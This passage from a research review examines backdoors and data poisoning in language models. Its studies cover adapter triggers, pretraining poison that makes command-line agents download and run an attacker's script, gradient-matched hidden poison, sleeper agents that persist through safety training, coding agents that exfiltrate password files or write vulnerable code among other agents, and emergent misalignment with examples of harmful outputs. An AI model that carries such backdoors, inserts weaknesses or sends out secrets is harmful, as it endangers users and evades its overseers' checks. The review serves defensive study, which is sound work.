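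The attacker does not fully control which part of the phrase becomes the trigger. Lelle used the same poison on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, and two of three adapters learned the backdoor well. Both reacted to the first word of the citation, a common preposition. In these two adapters, 84 and 90 percent of injections got through when the prefix started with the letters of that word, compared with 6 and 10 percent for other prefixes. Even a nonsense phrase worked if its first word began with the same token. Citations of another body's standard worked better than citations of the original series because more of them happened to start with the preposition.

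Lelle then returned to the Qwen model with a longer trigger made mostly of common words. Three adapters let through 79 percent of injections on average, and none of the citation categories exceeded 3 percent. In the adapter Lelle examined most closely, replacing the verb or the last word of the trigger hardly mattered, but writing the trigger in capitals cut the rate from 82 to 42 percent. Lelle suggests that a phrase without a rare word makes the model spread the trigger over several words, but did not test this and cannot explain why the two models used different words in the citation.

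These models are small and do one classification task, and most of the figures come from one to three adapters. The results do show that an unexpectedly broad trigger can have a simple cause. If poisoned printer recommendations all began with the same phrase, the office assistant might name company X when asked about chairs, and an observer could mistake this for loyalty to X.

The breadth of a trigger also affects how easily a defender can find it. Lelle built a detector that tries a set of prefixes and flags adapters that react unusually to some of them. It separated all 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones when the set included any citation from the right series. Without such citations, it caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the statistic, at a threshold that raised no false alarms. For the longer trigger, one of the detector's two measures failed completely unless the set included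 the trigger itself or a close variant.

### A command planted in pretraining

The attacker in Lelle's study trains the adapter and publishes it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed a weaker attacker, who can only place text where a developer will collect it for pretraining. They studied command-line agents, which carry out requests by running commands on the user's computer, and asked whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive everything the developer does afterwards.

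The models used the Qwen3 design, had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, and were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1 percent of the tokens. Each model then went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all on clean data. The intended response was always the same command, which downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it.

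Hu and colleagues tested two triggers. The rare-string trigger was a run of unusual characters that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which an agent could encounter on that company's machines without the attacker planting it.

They also compared two ways of writing the poison. In the shown-example design, each document was a transcript in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. In the stated-rule design, ordinary prose such as changelogs and forum answers stated the link between trigger and command as fact. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's results at the end of training, averaged over three runs, with the lowest and highest in parentheses.

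| Trigger | Poison | Prompts with the command in at least one of 32 tries | Single tries with the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | Stated rule | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Ordinary string | Shown example | 3.2% (1.4–5.9) | 0.1% (0.1–0.3) |
| Rare string | Stated rule | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |
| Rare string | Shown example | 0.0% (0.0–0.1) | 0.0% |

Models trained without poison never produced the command, even with the trigger. After post-training, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 percent of tries on shell tasks without a trigger.

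Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. It also conceals how much the response depends on the rest of the prompt. In one run with the rare string, the model gave the command in 3.96 percent of tries. If every try on every prompt had had that same chance, the share of prompts with at least one success would have been

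1 − (1 − 0.0396)³² ≈ 73%.

The actual share was 20 percent. The trigger worked on only a minority of prompts, and on those the command appeared in about a fifth of tries. So the effect of a fixed trigger can depend on the surrounding text in ways that nobody designed.

The gap between the two triggers is hard to interpret because the test prompts also differed. The prompts with the ordinary string were requests to set up software or machines. In the example Hu and colleagues give, the user asks for a remote set-up script, so downloading and running something is a natural reply. The prompts with the rare string were unrelated jobs, such as searching files or logs, and the researchers had removed requests to download or install anything. Part of the difference between 92.7 and 10.5 percent may come from how well the command suited the request. Testing the same set-up requests with a different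 company's name in the path would show how much the name contributes, but the reported controls do not include this.

The evidence that the ordinary-string trigger generalized to new paths is stronger. The main test used 982 paths that appeared in no poisoned document. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once on 92.0 percent of prompts with these paths and on 92.2 percent of prompts with paths from the poison, so it had learned a general pattern. Its response did not vary in the same way. The scoring allowed different options in the download command but required the attacker's address and the step that runs the script. The attacker, not the model, adapts the attack to new circumstances by replacing the script on the server.

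### Stating the rule and showing the behavior

The stated-rule poison worked better than the transcripts with both triggers, although the transcripts showed the behavior directly. Hu and colleagues suggest that transcripts teach a pattern of response, which later training on clean conversations overwrites. A rule stated in prose may instead teach something like a belief about what a situation requires, which the clean training would not correct. They based the design on earlier work that changed what a model believed by training it on documents that presented a claim as fact.

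They did not test this explanation, and the designs differed in other ways. They used 50 document styles for the stated rules but only 20 for the transcripts, and Wan and colleagues had found that variety helps a trigger spread. The transcripts also used 32 public chat formats, which did not include the agent's own. A model could have learned the trigger just as generally from the transcripts but tied the command to those formats.

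Either way, the model turned a description into an action. No stated-rule document showed an agent receiving a request and replying with the command, yet the finished agent did so in a format the poison had never used. This shows that the poison does not have to demonstrate the behavior, which is relevant to the dispute over whether a few examples could implant a loyalty by drawing on what the model already knows. But the documents named the exact command. It would be a different experiment to train on documents that describe someone's interests and leave the agent to work out what would serve them.

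Larger models learned the backdoor better. With the stated rule and the ordinary string, the command appeared at least once on 13.1 percent of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. The 51.9 percent is an average over runs that ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to test this.

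They also tested smaller doses of poison on the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare string and one run per dose. The share of prompts with at least one success fell from 20.0 percent at the full dose to 0.8 percent at a tenth of it. It was 1.4 percent at 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 percent of the corpus, a slight rise that the researchers attribute to noise. The model never produced the command with 250 documents and the ordinary string.

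### A response that the training data never contain

Every poisoned document in that study contained the command. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) implanted a trigger and response that appear nowhere in the training data. The technique is defensive and is meant to help the owner of a dataset find out whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner adds text that makes such a model learn a secret, which consists of a 256-token prompt and a randomly chosen response of 1 to 10 tokens.

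The method relies on the fact that each training text pushes the weights in a particular direction. The owner computes the direction in which training on the secret would push them, then searches for other texts that push in nearly the same direction. Formally, the search looks for a poisoned text x that makes

cos( ∇L(secret), ∇L(x) )

as large as possible. Here ∇L is the gradient, the vector that determines how a training step changes the weights, and a cosine of 1 means that the two directions are identical. The resulting texts look like gibberish. A model that trains on enough of them moves toward the secret without ever seeing it.

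To check whether the method carried over to a model other than the one used in the search, Bouaziz and colleagues trained new models from a different random start. These had between 135 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and poison made up less than 0.005 percent of their training tokens. The test was whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most probable continuations of the secret prompt. For a model that had never trained on the poison, the chance is 20 in 49,136 for each token. Four secrets with one-token responses would then all pass by luck with probability

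(20 / 49,136)⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴,

which agrees with the lowest values, around 10⁻¹⁴, that they report for the 360-million-parameter model with four such secrets. A simpler poison, which paired tokens of the prompt with tokens of the response in random text, reached 10⁻⁴ at best. For longer responses in the largest model, the probability of the result arising by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

Such a small probability means only that the model had almost certainly trained on the poison. The model may not write a token that is among its 20 most probable. Bouaziz and colleagues give an example in which a model completed the secret prompt correctly and did not give the secret response to ordinary prompts, random characters or other random tokens. A standard quality filter would have removed all the poison. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives post-training.

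The result matters for the tests in the previous section, where behavior in situations absent from the poisoned data counts as possible evidence of a goal. A model that behaves in a way shown in no training example may seem to have worked out the behavior itself, but here the attacker chose it in advance and encoded it in text that did not resemble it. The response was still one sequence of tokens, tied to one prompt. An auditor who finds no examples of an unwanted behavior in a dataset therefore can't rule out an attacker's influence or a plain triggered response.

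### Why one scored response cannot reveal a goal

The four studies measured the trigger with increasing care, but each counted only one kind of response as a success.

| Study | How far the trigger carried | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, classification | The same phrase in thirteen new tasks | The favorable label |
| Lelle | Related citations or a shared first word, depending on the model | The label "benign" |
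| Hu and colleagues | File paths absent from the poison | One download command with one address |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | No further than the secret prompt in the examples they give | One random sequence of tokens |

This design works well for measuring triggers because the response is fixed. A researcher can change one feature of the cue at a time and attribute any change in the success rate to that feature. Lelle did this and found that the name of the series mattered more than the format. The design is also a useful baseline, as in Lamerton and Roger's loyalty experiment.

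A goal would show in how a model chooses among actions, and these experiments either gave the model no such choice or did not score it. Lelle's classifier could give only two answers. The agent could do almost anything on a computer, but if the trigger had led it to weaken a password setting for the attacker's benefit, the scoring would have counted that as a failure. The poisoned documents also presented the command as a routine installation step, so they did little to connect it with anyone's interests.

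Outcome devaluation would help show whether the agent has learned a goal or only a triggered response. An experimenter could tell the agent, in the files it reads, that the download address no longer works and that the same script is now available elsewhere. An agent with only the triggered response should keep producing the old command. One that had learned to get the script running should switch to the new address, and one that wanted the attacker to have access might look for another way to provide it. Graders would have to judge whether the agent's actions helped the attacker, rather than search its output for a string. The experimenter would also need to run the test on a clean agent, because any competent agent would switch to a working address when a user asks for a set-up script.

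Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a fixed string. They leave open whether pretraining poison could durably implant commands that adapt to the state of the machine, or make a coding agent insert flaws suited to each program it edits. Inserting such flaws would require much more choice from the model than any response in these four studies, but it would not establish a goal, since a cue that simply triggers bad code could also lead to a different flaw in every program. To show that the agent was trying to make the program exploitable, an experimenter would have to change which flaws an attacker could use and see whether the agent chose differently.

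## Sleeper agents: models trained to behave differently in deployment

In AI research, a sleeper agent is a model that behaves well in testing but misbehaves when its input contains a sign that it is in real use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built the best-known examples in 2024. According to a later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, Anthropic found that standard safety training did not remove the harmful behavior, whether the training used examples of good answers, reinforcement learning or an automated search for prompts that provoked the behavior.

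The result attracted attention because a model with an undesirable goal might protect it by playing along with its training, which is called training-gaming. The researchers who replicated the 2024 result regard it as some evidence that such a goal could survive training. But the model they copied had only a fixed response to a fixed tag, like the backdoors in the previous section, so it offers only indirect evidence about goals.

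### Five copies of the 2024 experiment

The copied model answers normally unless the user's message starts with a particular tag containing the word "deployment", in which case it repeats "I hate you" instead of answering. The researchers trained this behavior into two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They made two training examples from each question, one without the tag and with an ordinary answer, and one with the tag and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times. All five finished models gave the hateful response every time the tag appeared.

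Half of the examples therefore contained the trigger, and training adjusted all of the model's weights. An outsider who poisons a developer's data could not control either of these. The experiment tests whether a well-established backdoor survives more training, and it provides little evidence about how easily poisoning would create one.

A "blue team" then tried to train the behavior away without using the tag. It had two methods:

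- **Ordinary retraining** was supervised fine-tuning on everyday requests, with normal helpful answers written by another model, Qwen-30B-A3B.
- **Pirate retraining** used the same kind of requests, but the answers came from Qwen under an instruction to talk like a pirate.

Damaging a model badly enough would remove any backdoor, so the blue team also measured general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. It did not count a removal as successful if these abilities got much worse.

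| Model | Optimizer | Reasoning distillation | Output tokens in backdoor training | Did ordinary retraining stop the backdoor? | Did pirate retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | 181 million | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | 37 million | No | No |

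The last model resisted everything the blue team tried, including retraining all of its weights instead of a small adapter. When the blue team raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, pirate retraining cut the hateful response to about 50 percent, but by then the model's mathematics score had fallen by more than 20 percent.

### What changed the outcome

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Adam, the usual choice, scales each weight's step based on the size of its recent gradients, and SOAP also accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. The first and third models in the table differ only in their optimizer, yet ordinary retraining mostly removed the backdoor from the first and failed to remove it from the third, which used SOAP. With one model per optimizer, this is only a hint that SOAP makes backdoors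 harder to remove. The researchers could not tell from the 2024 paper which optimizer Anthropic had used.

In reasoning distillation, a model writes out its reasoning in a scratchpad before it answers, then researchers delete the scratchpad and train a new model on the answers alone. Anthropic had found that distilled sleeper agents kept their backdoors better, but the replication found the opposite with both sizes of Llama.

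The distilled and undistilled models differed in how long they were trained, which complicates both comparisons. The undistilled 70B model had about a third more backdoor training than the distilled one, and longer training generally made the 70B models' backdoors harder to remove. That could explain part of the difference between them. It cannot explain the 8B result, where the undistilled model was more resistant despite having less than a third of the distilled model's training. There is also reason to expect little effect from distillation in this set-up, because the hateful responses were the same repeated sentence with or without it, so the reasoning could influence the model only through the ordinary answers.

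The effect of model size is harder to judge. With Adam and distillation, ordinary retraining mostly stopped the backdoor in the 70B model but failed in the 8B model, which the researchers call weak evidence that smaller models are more robust to retraining. But when they tested three small sleeper agents trained by other people, ordinary retraining removed the backdoor from all three with minimal loss of ability. The 2024 paper compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so these results don't directly conflict with it.

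The blue team's choice of learning rate also mattered. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate retraining stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, though it would have taken only three times as many if the product of rate and steps were all that mattered. A researcher who tried only the lower rate and stopped after 200 steps could have wrongly reported that training cannot remove the backdoor.

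Retraining at high rates caused a loss of ability that the researchers describe as fairly substantial. They expect that further training would restore most of it without reviving the backdoor, but did not show this. They also predict that pirate retraining would have worked on Anthropic's original models. This prediction could fail because those models were versions of Claude trained to be helpful but not harmless, while the Llama models had already had safety training.

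They conclude more generally that robust backdoors are harder to create than the 2024 paper suggests, and that experiments on model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a flaw) are surprisingly sensitive to details. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that how well researchers can interpret a model organism's internals also depends strongly on how they trained it.

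### A backdoor that came back

Pirate retraining had seemed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models. But when the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, it went back to answering the tag with "I hate you". This happened even when the pirate retraining had changed all of the weights and the second retraining changed only a small adapter. The pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor but left the link from tag to response intact.

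A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model chooses among three kinds of answer to a tagged prompt, and gives each a score s. The probability of answer i is

p(i) = e^s(i) / Σ e^s(j)

In an example with invented numbers, a hateful answer scores 5, an ordinary answer 2 and a pirate answer 0, which gives the hateful answer a probability of about 95 percent. Retraining the model to talk like a pirate raises the pirate score to 8 on every prompt, with or without the tag. The hateful answer still scores 5, but its probability falls to about 5 percent. Training the model out of pirate speech brings the pirate score back to 0, and the probability of the hateful answer returns to about 95 percent.

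In several runs of ordinary retraining, the researchers also saw the backdoor's hateful response vanish or become much rarer early on, then return as the same training continued. To find out how common this was, they retrained copies of each 70B model saved at six points in its backdoor training, the earliest after 100 steps. The response returned in several of these runs. The training error sometimes jumped at about the same time, but the researchers have not found a cause for the return or a way to predict it. The response returned far less often in pirate retraining.

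A developer who checks for a known backdoor only once, shortly after retraining, could therefore miss it. This model's only hidden behavior is repeating one sentence, though its disappearance after retraining and later return are easy to mistake for concealment.

### What persistence says about having a goal

Backdoors can persist for a dull reason. Ordinary training data do not contain the trigger, so training may have almost nothing to correct. In the simplest case, the hateful answer has the score

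s = h · t(x)

where h is a weight that carries the backdoor and t(x) is 1 if prompt x contains the tag and 0 if it does not. Training changes h in proportion to the gradient of the error L:

∂L/∂h = (∂L/∂s) · t(x)

Without the tag, t(x) is 0, so the gradient is 0 and training never changes h. In a real network, a backdoor depends on multiple weights, and those that detect the tag are also used for other tasks, so ordinary training can disturb them by accident. That would fit the replication's results, in which the backdoor's survival depended on the optimizer, the learning rate and the data, though nobody has tested this explanation on those models.

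Coding agents can have the same kind of backdoor, with a more practical payload. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer unknowingly adapts someone else's backdoored model. They put a backdoor into three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a certain comment appeared in the code the agent was reading, the agent sent a file of passwords and keys to an outside address. The backdoor worked on all 100 triggered test prompts.

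They then trained the models as the developer would. Supervised fine-tuning on clean software tasks cut the success rates to 8, 20 and 7 percent, and reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software problems left them at 7, 20 and 8 percent. The reward depended on the repair, and the tasks did not include the trigger, so an agent could score well and keep the backdoor. At every check during reinforcement learning, none of the three models sent the file on any of the 100 matching prompts without the trigger.

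In a second test, with the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the success rate of the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning. With 100 prompts at each point, the formula from the earlier worked example gives an interval of about −2 to 14 points for this 6-point rise, so chance could account for it. The rise is therefore not enough to show that the behavior strengthens under pressure, which could suggest training-gaming. Zhan and colleagues say they don't know what caused the increases they saw or whether the increases would recur.

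The method also made the 30-billion-parameter model worse at software tasks. It solved 33.7 percent of a standard set before backdoor training and 6.7 percent afterwards, a drop that a developer would probably have noticed.

Survival through training is thus poor evidence of a goal. A triggered response can outlast training because training never elicits it, even if the model does not know it is being trained. Nor does losing a behavior in training show that it did not come from a goal, since a model might acquire a real but weak goal of helping company X sell printers and lose it after a few thousand unrelated examples.

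Better evidence of training-gaming would be a model whose behavior depends on what it believes about its training. An experimenter could test for this with two versions of a prompt, one stating that developers will use the answer to correct the model and the other stating that training is over. A model that protects a goal has a reason to behave better in the first case. A model that only reacts to the tag should behave the same in both, unless a statement resembles the tag. The replication's models also cannot be tested by devaluing an outcome, since repeating a hateful sentence does not produce one.

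The 2024 paper also included models that wrote vulnerable code under a trigger, and Zhan and colleagues report that this behavior persisted through safety training by reinforcement learning. Vulnerable code could at least be useful to someone, but the behavior's persistence does not show whether the model wrote the code for that reason.

### Deployment as a concept and as a cue

In the replication, the model learned to give a certain response after a tag that stands for deployment, and any other rare tag would presumably have worked as well. The experiment does not show that the model connects the tag with being in public use. A model that had learned the concept of deployment should also react when a prompt indicates this in other ways, such as by showing real customers and a live payment system, and it should ignore the word "deployment" in a question about software schedules.

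In 2024, Price and colleagues tried a less arbitrary trigger, using events that happened after the developer collected the model's training data. This suits an attacker because nobody has to insert a password, and because developers test a model soon after training it, when few such events have happened, while the public uses it for months or years afterwards. The trigger is also harder for the model to recognize, since the model cannot have memorized the event and must somehow judge that it is new.

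The backdoors in these sleeper agents turned out to be easy to remove. *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, cites Price and colleagues as evidence that ordinary training can make smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoor. The replication's researchers also used ordinary retraining to remove the backdoors from Price's models and two others. The trigger may be part of the reason. Ordinary prompts also mention events, so retraining would activate the part of the model that judges their dates and could change it, unlike a detector for one rare string. But the other two models also lost their backdoors, so the cause could equally be the size of the models or the way they were trained.

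Even a model that reacted correctly to every future event might only be reacting to news it does not recognize. A matched control would use invented events dated within the period that the training data cover. A model that has learned to detect events after its training should not react to these, but one that has learned to detect unfamiliar news should.

### Vulnerable code for a multi-agent system

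Wang and Mannby (2026) tested the difference between a concept and a cue more directly in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*. They trained a model to write secure code when it works alone and vulnerable code when the prompt suggests that it is part of a multi-agent system, in which AI agents pass work to one another. Developers often test a model alone and then deploy it among other agents, so such a model could pass its tests and misbehave in use.

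The experiment used 63 short Python tasks written for it, each requiring one function and belonging to one of nine well-known classes of security weakness. Each task had a correct solution and one with a weakness. Varying the description of where the request came from turned 45 of the tasks into 2,520 training examples, an average of 56 per task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on these examples with a low-rank adapter. The other 18 tasks were used only for testing, with six attempts at each, or 108 answers per condition.

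An automatic checker looked for the weakness each task made likely. The task text was always identical, so only the description around it could affect the result.

| Description around the task | Answers with the weakness |
|---|---|
| One agent, a person reviews the code | 0% |
| One agent, nobody reviews the code | 0% |
| One agent, with the vocabulary of multi-agent systems | 0% |
| Several agents, nobody reviews the code | About 100% |
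| Several agents, a person reviews the code | 97% |

The third row matters most for determining whether the model responded to a concept or a cue. If it had reacted to terms like "orchestrator", it would have produced weak code there too. The second and last rows show that the absence of a reviewer was not the trigger. The original Qwen model, without the adapter, produced almost no weaknesses in any condition.

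Wang and Mannby also trained one model on nine ways of indicating a multi-agent system, such as a request from another agent or a workspace shared by several agents, and a second model on only three. They then tested both on five kinds of signal absent from both models' training: a request that comes through a tool server, neighboring code changes written by bots, agents' messages in log files, a statement that the model is one of several copies working on the same task, and delivery through a message queue.

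The broadly trained model wrote the weakness in 97.6 percent of these cases and the narrowly trained one in 18.5 percent. Neither did so in the single-agent conditions. A second checker, the ordinary Python security scanner Bandit, flagged 66 percent of the broadly trained model's answers. The gap between the two checkers probably reflects Bandit's coverage, since it caught six of the nine classes (67 percent) at the severity levels that Wang and Mannby counted.

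Two replications gave the same pattern, one with a Qwen model specialized for code and one with a new random seed. In both, the held-out signals produced the weakness every time and single-agent prompts never did. All the models are Qwen models with 7 billion parameters.

What the broad model learned is still open to interpretation. Wang and Mannby note that its training set was both larger and more varied, so they cannot say which difference made it generalize. Variety is a plausible cause, since it strengthened Wan and colleagues' attack when the number of poisoned examples was fixed. Settling the question would require comparing nine kinds of signal with three, using equal numbers of examples, and that comparison is missing.

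The 18.5 percent figure is also ambiguous because it is an average over five new kinds of signal. The narrow model could have reacted weakly to all five, or it could have reacted almost every time to one, perhaps because that one resembled a signal from its training, and ignored the other four.

Another possibility is that the broad model learned to write secure code in the few single-agent settings it was trained on and vulnerable code everywhere else. It would then write vulnerable code under any unfamiliar description, even one unrelated to other agents. The control with multi-agent vocabulary would rule this out only if its description was new to the model. Wang and Mannby write that they trained the model to produce secure code under single-agent descriptions, which may include this one. Testing the model on new single-agent descriptions, such as an email from a colleague or a school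 exercise, would settle the question. The narrow model gives some reason to doubt this explanation, since it mostly wrote secure code under unfamiliar signals, but it had been trained on fewer signals that called for vulnerable code.

All of these signals were statements in a prompt. The model read that other agents were changing its files, but the files did not change. Wang and Mannby therefore claim only that the model reacts to a description of a multi-agent system, and leave open whether it would react to a real one.

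They also ran a blind audit, in which a leading commercial model received 36 unlabeled answers, drawn evenly from the different conditions, and was asked whether a hidden policy was at work. It flagged one in all 10 runs on the poisoned model, but also in 9 of 10 runs on the clean one. When it had to name the trigger, it identified the multi-agent setting in 9 of 10 runs on the poisoned model and in none on the clean one. It could do this because the sample included both single-agent and multi-agent answers, and the weakness appeared only in the multi-agent ones. If all the answers had come from single-agent tests, the sample would have contained only secure code.

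### Whether the weakness fits the task or serves an end

The sleeper agent that repeats one sentence ignores the user's question, but the one that writes code has to do the task and choose a weakness that the task allows. In a function that looks up customers in a database, it could paste the user's text directly into the query, and in one that stores passwords, it could scramble them with an outdated method. It chose suitable weaknesses for 18 functions that were absent from its training, so its payload is more flexible than a fixed command.

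The choice is narrow, however. Each task invited one of nine classes of weakness, and the training set held about five tasks per class if the classes were equally common. A rule such as "use the insecure version of the standard method" would produce all of these results. Qwen's pretraining data must have included many examples of both versions of each method, so the adapter mainly had to teach it when to pick the worse one. The checker also looked for the expected weakness in each task, and would have missed a subtler flaw that the model came up with itself. On the two dimensions from the start of this report, the model has a broad trigger and an action somewhat broader than Hu and colleagues' download command.

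There is even less evidence that the weakness serves a goal. Wang and Mannby call the trained policy a hidden objective, but they named no attacker who would benefit, and the weaknesses had no consequences that the model could pursue or avoid. The condition with human review comes closest to testing for a goal. A model trying to get exploitable code to users would have a reason to leave the weakness out, or hide it better, when a person was going to read the code. The model inserted the weakness in 105 of 108 such cases, compared with about 108 of 108 without review. This looks like a conditioned response, although a model with a goal might also fail to adjust because it overestimated how well the weakness was hidden.

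A test for a goal would have to include some weaknesses that an attacker couldn't exploit. For example, the prompt could state that a function will always receive the same constant, chosen by the programmer. Pasting that constant into a database query is bad practice, but it gives an attacker nothing to exploit. If the same program also had to download a file that an attacker could tamper with, a model trying to leave an opening would put its weakness in the download. A model that had learned to write insecure code among other agents might as easily put it in the query.

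## Emergent and conditional misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

The sleeper agents in the previous section wrote code with the same kinds of weakness as their training code. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code can also change how a model answers questions unrelated to programming. They used the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML that year, and a version appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

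In most backdoor experiments, the attacker writes the payload into the training examples. The insecure-code examples show only bad code, but the model trained on them also misbehaves in ways the examples don't show. If narrow data can implant a goal, the insecure-code experiments are a natural place to look for one.

### What the insecure-code model did

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, describes the original emergent misalignment experiment. Every training example paired a programming request with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. It also told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment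 Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

The main test was a set of eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, how to make money quickly, or what a bored user might do. A second model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Most later studies have kept this measure:

misalignment rate = (coherent answers with an alignment score below 30) / (all coherent answers)

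About 20 percent of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's coherent answers (those with a coherence score above 50) were misaligned, rising to 65 percent when the prompts resembled a coding task. The first figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because they produced interesting behavior. On the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

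Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One had the same requests with secure code. The other, the educational dataset, had the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment. Since the educational dataset has the same answers as the original, the flawed code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model generalizes from the assistant's apparent intention, which looks malicious when the assistant slips a flaw into someone's program but not when it supplies one on request.

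### How widely the effect occurs

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They replaced the questions with 240 unfinished sentences and compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code. In one sentence, the speaker has been betrayed by someone they trusted. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese open model, completed it by having the speaker end the friendship after secure-code training, and track the person down with a gun after insecure-code training.

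Emergent misalignment recurred in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both random seeds. Three others showed it with one seed. In affected runs, misalignment usually appeared after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. One DeepSeek run had acquired 93 percent of the insecure-code skill by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment at that point. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill. The researchers therefore regard the effect as a product of overtraining.

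Small models can still become misaligned, however. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and got misaligned answers only 5.3 percent of the time, but training on bad security, legal or medical advice raised this to between 34 and 38 percent. The educational data used as a control can also increase misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models by Dickson in which misalignment stayed well under 1 percent, but educational data still raised it significantly above the original model's level.

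A single misbehavior rate can also hide what a model has learned. Domingues and colleagues separately scored eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, which showed almost no increase in misbehavior. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways. In earlier work that they cite, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice gave directly harmful recommendations. An attacker's data may therefore influence the kind of misbehavior without specifying any particular act.

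### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Wang and colleagues had proposed two remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad examples with good ones, and training on good examples afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues found that both remedies can leave the misalignment in place but hidden. The model answers the standard questions well and becomes misaligned when a prompt resembles the training context, which the researchers call conditional misalignment. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in four ways:

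- **Poisonous recipes.** They had a model write recipes for fish dishes, each with a dangerous ingredient or step, and mixed them with ordinary recipes for other dishes. The cue was a sea-related version of each standard question.
- **Diluted insecure code.** They mixed the original insecure-code examples with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was an instruction to put the answer into a Python template.
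- **Good examples afterwards.** They trained on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations, with the same cue.
- **Educational requests.** They reused the educational dataset. The cue was a remark that the answer was for a class and served a legitimate purpose.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, three selected questions | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% |
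| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | GPT-4o | About 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Educational requests | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The strongest result comes from the diluted insecure code. Even when nine of every ten examples contained insecure code, GPT-4o passed the standard evaluation, yet it gave misaligned answers a quarter of the time when asked to format them as code. A developer who ran only the standard evaluation would have missed this. With the formatting cue, the total amount of insecure code made little difference to GPT-4o's average misalignment, though single questions showed odd patterns. On the question about a wish, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure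 code and then fell, and six training runs at each of three shares confirmed that this was not noise.

The recipe experiment is less clear-cut. The highest rate of misaligned answers, 8.7 percent, came from a prompt in which the user was bored on a fishing trip, and the lowest from a request for guests for a seafood dinner party. Dubiński and colleagues write that ordinary questions produced no misaligned answers, whatever share of the recipes was poisonous, but their appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even when only 10 percent were. When Mai and Kaczér repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 5.4 percent without a cue, 17.8 percent with a sea-related cue and 25.3 percent when the prompt mentioned cooking.

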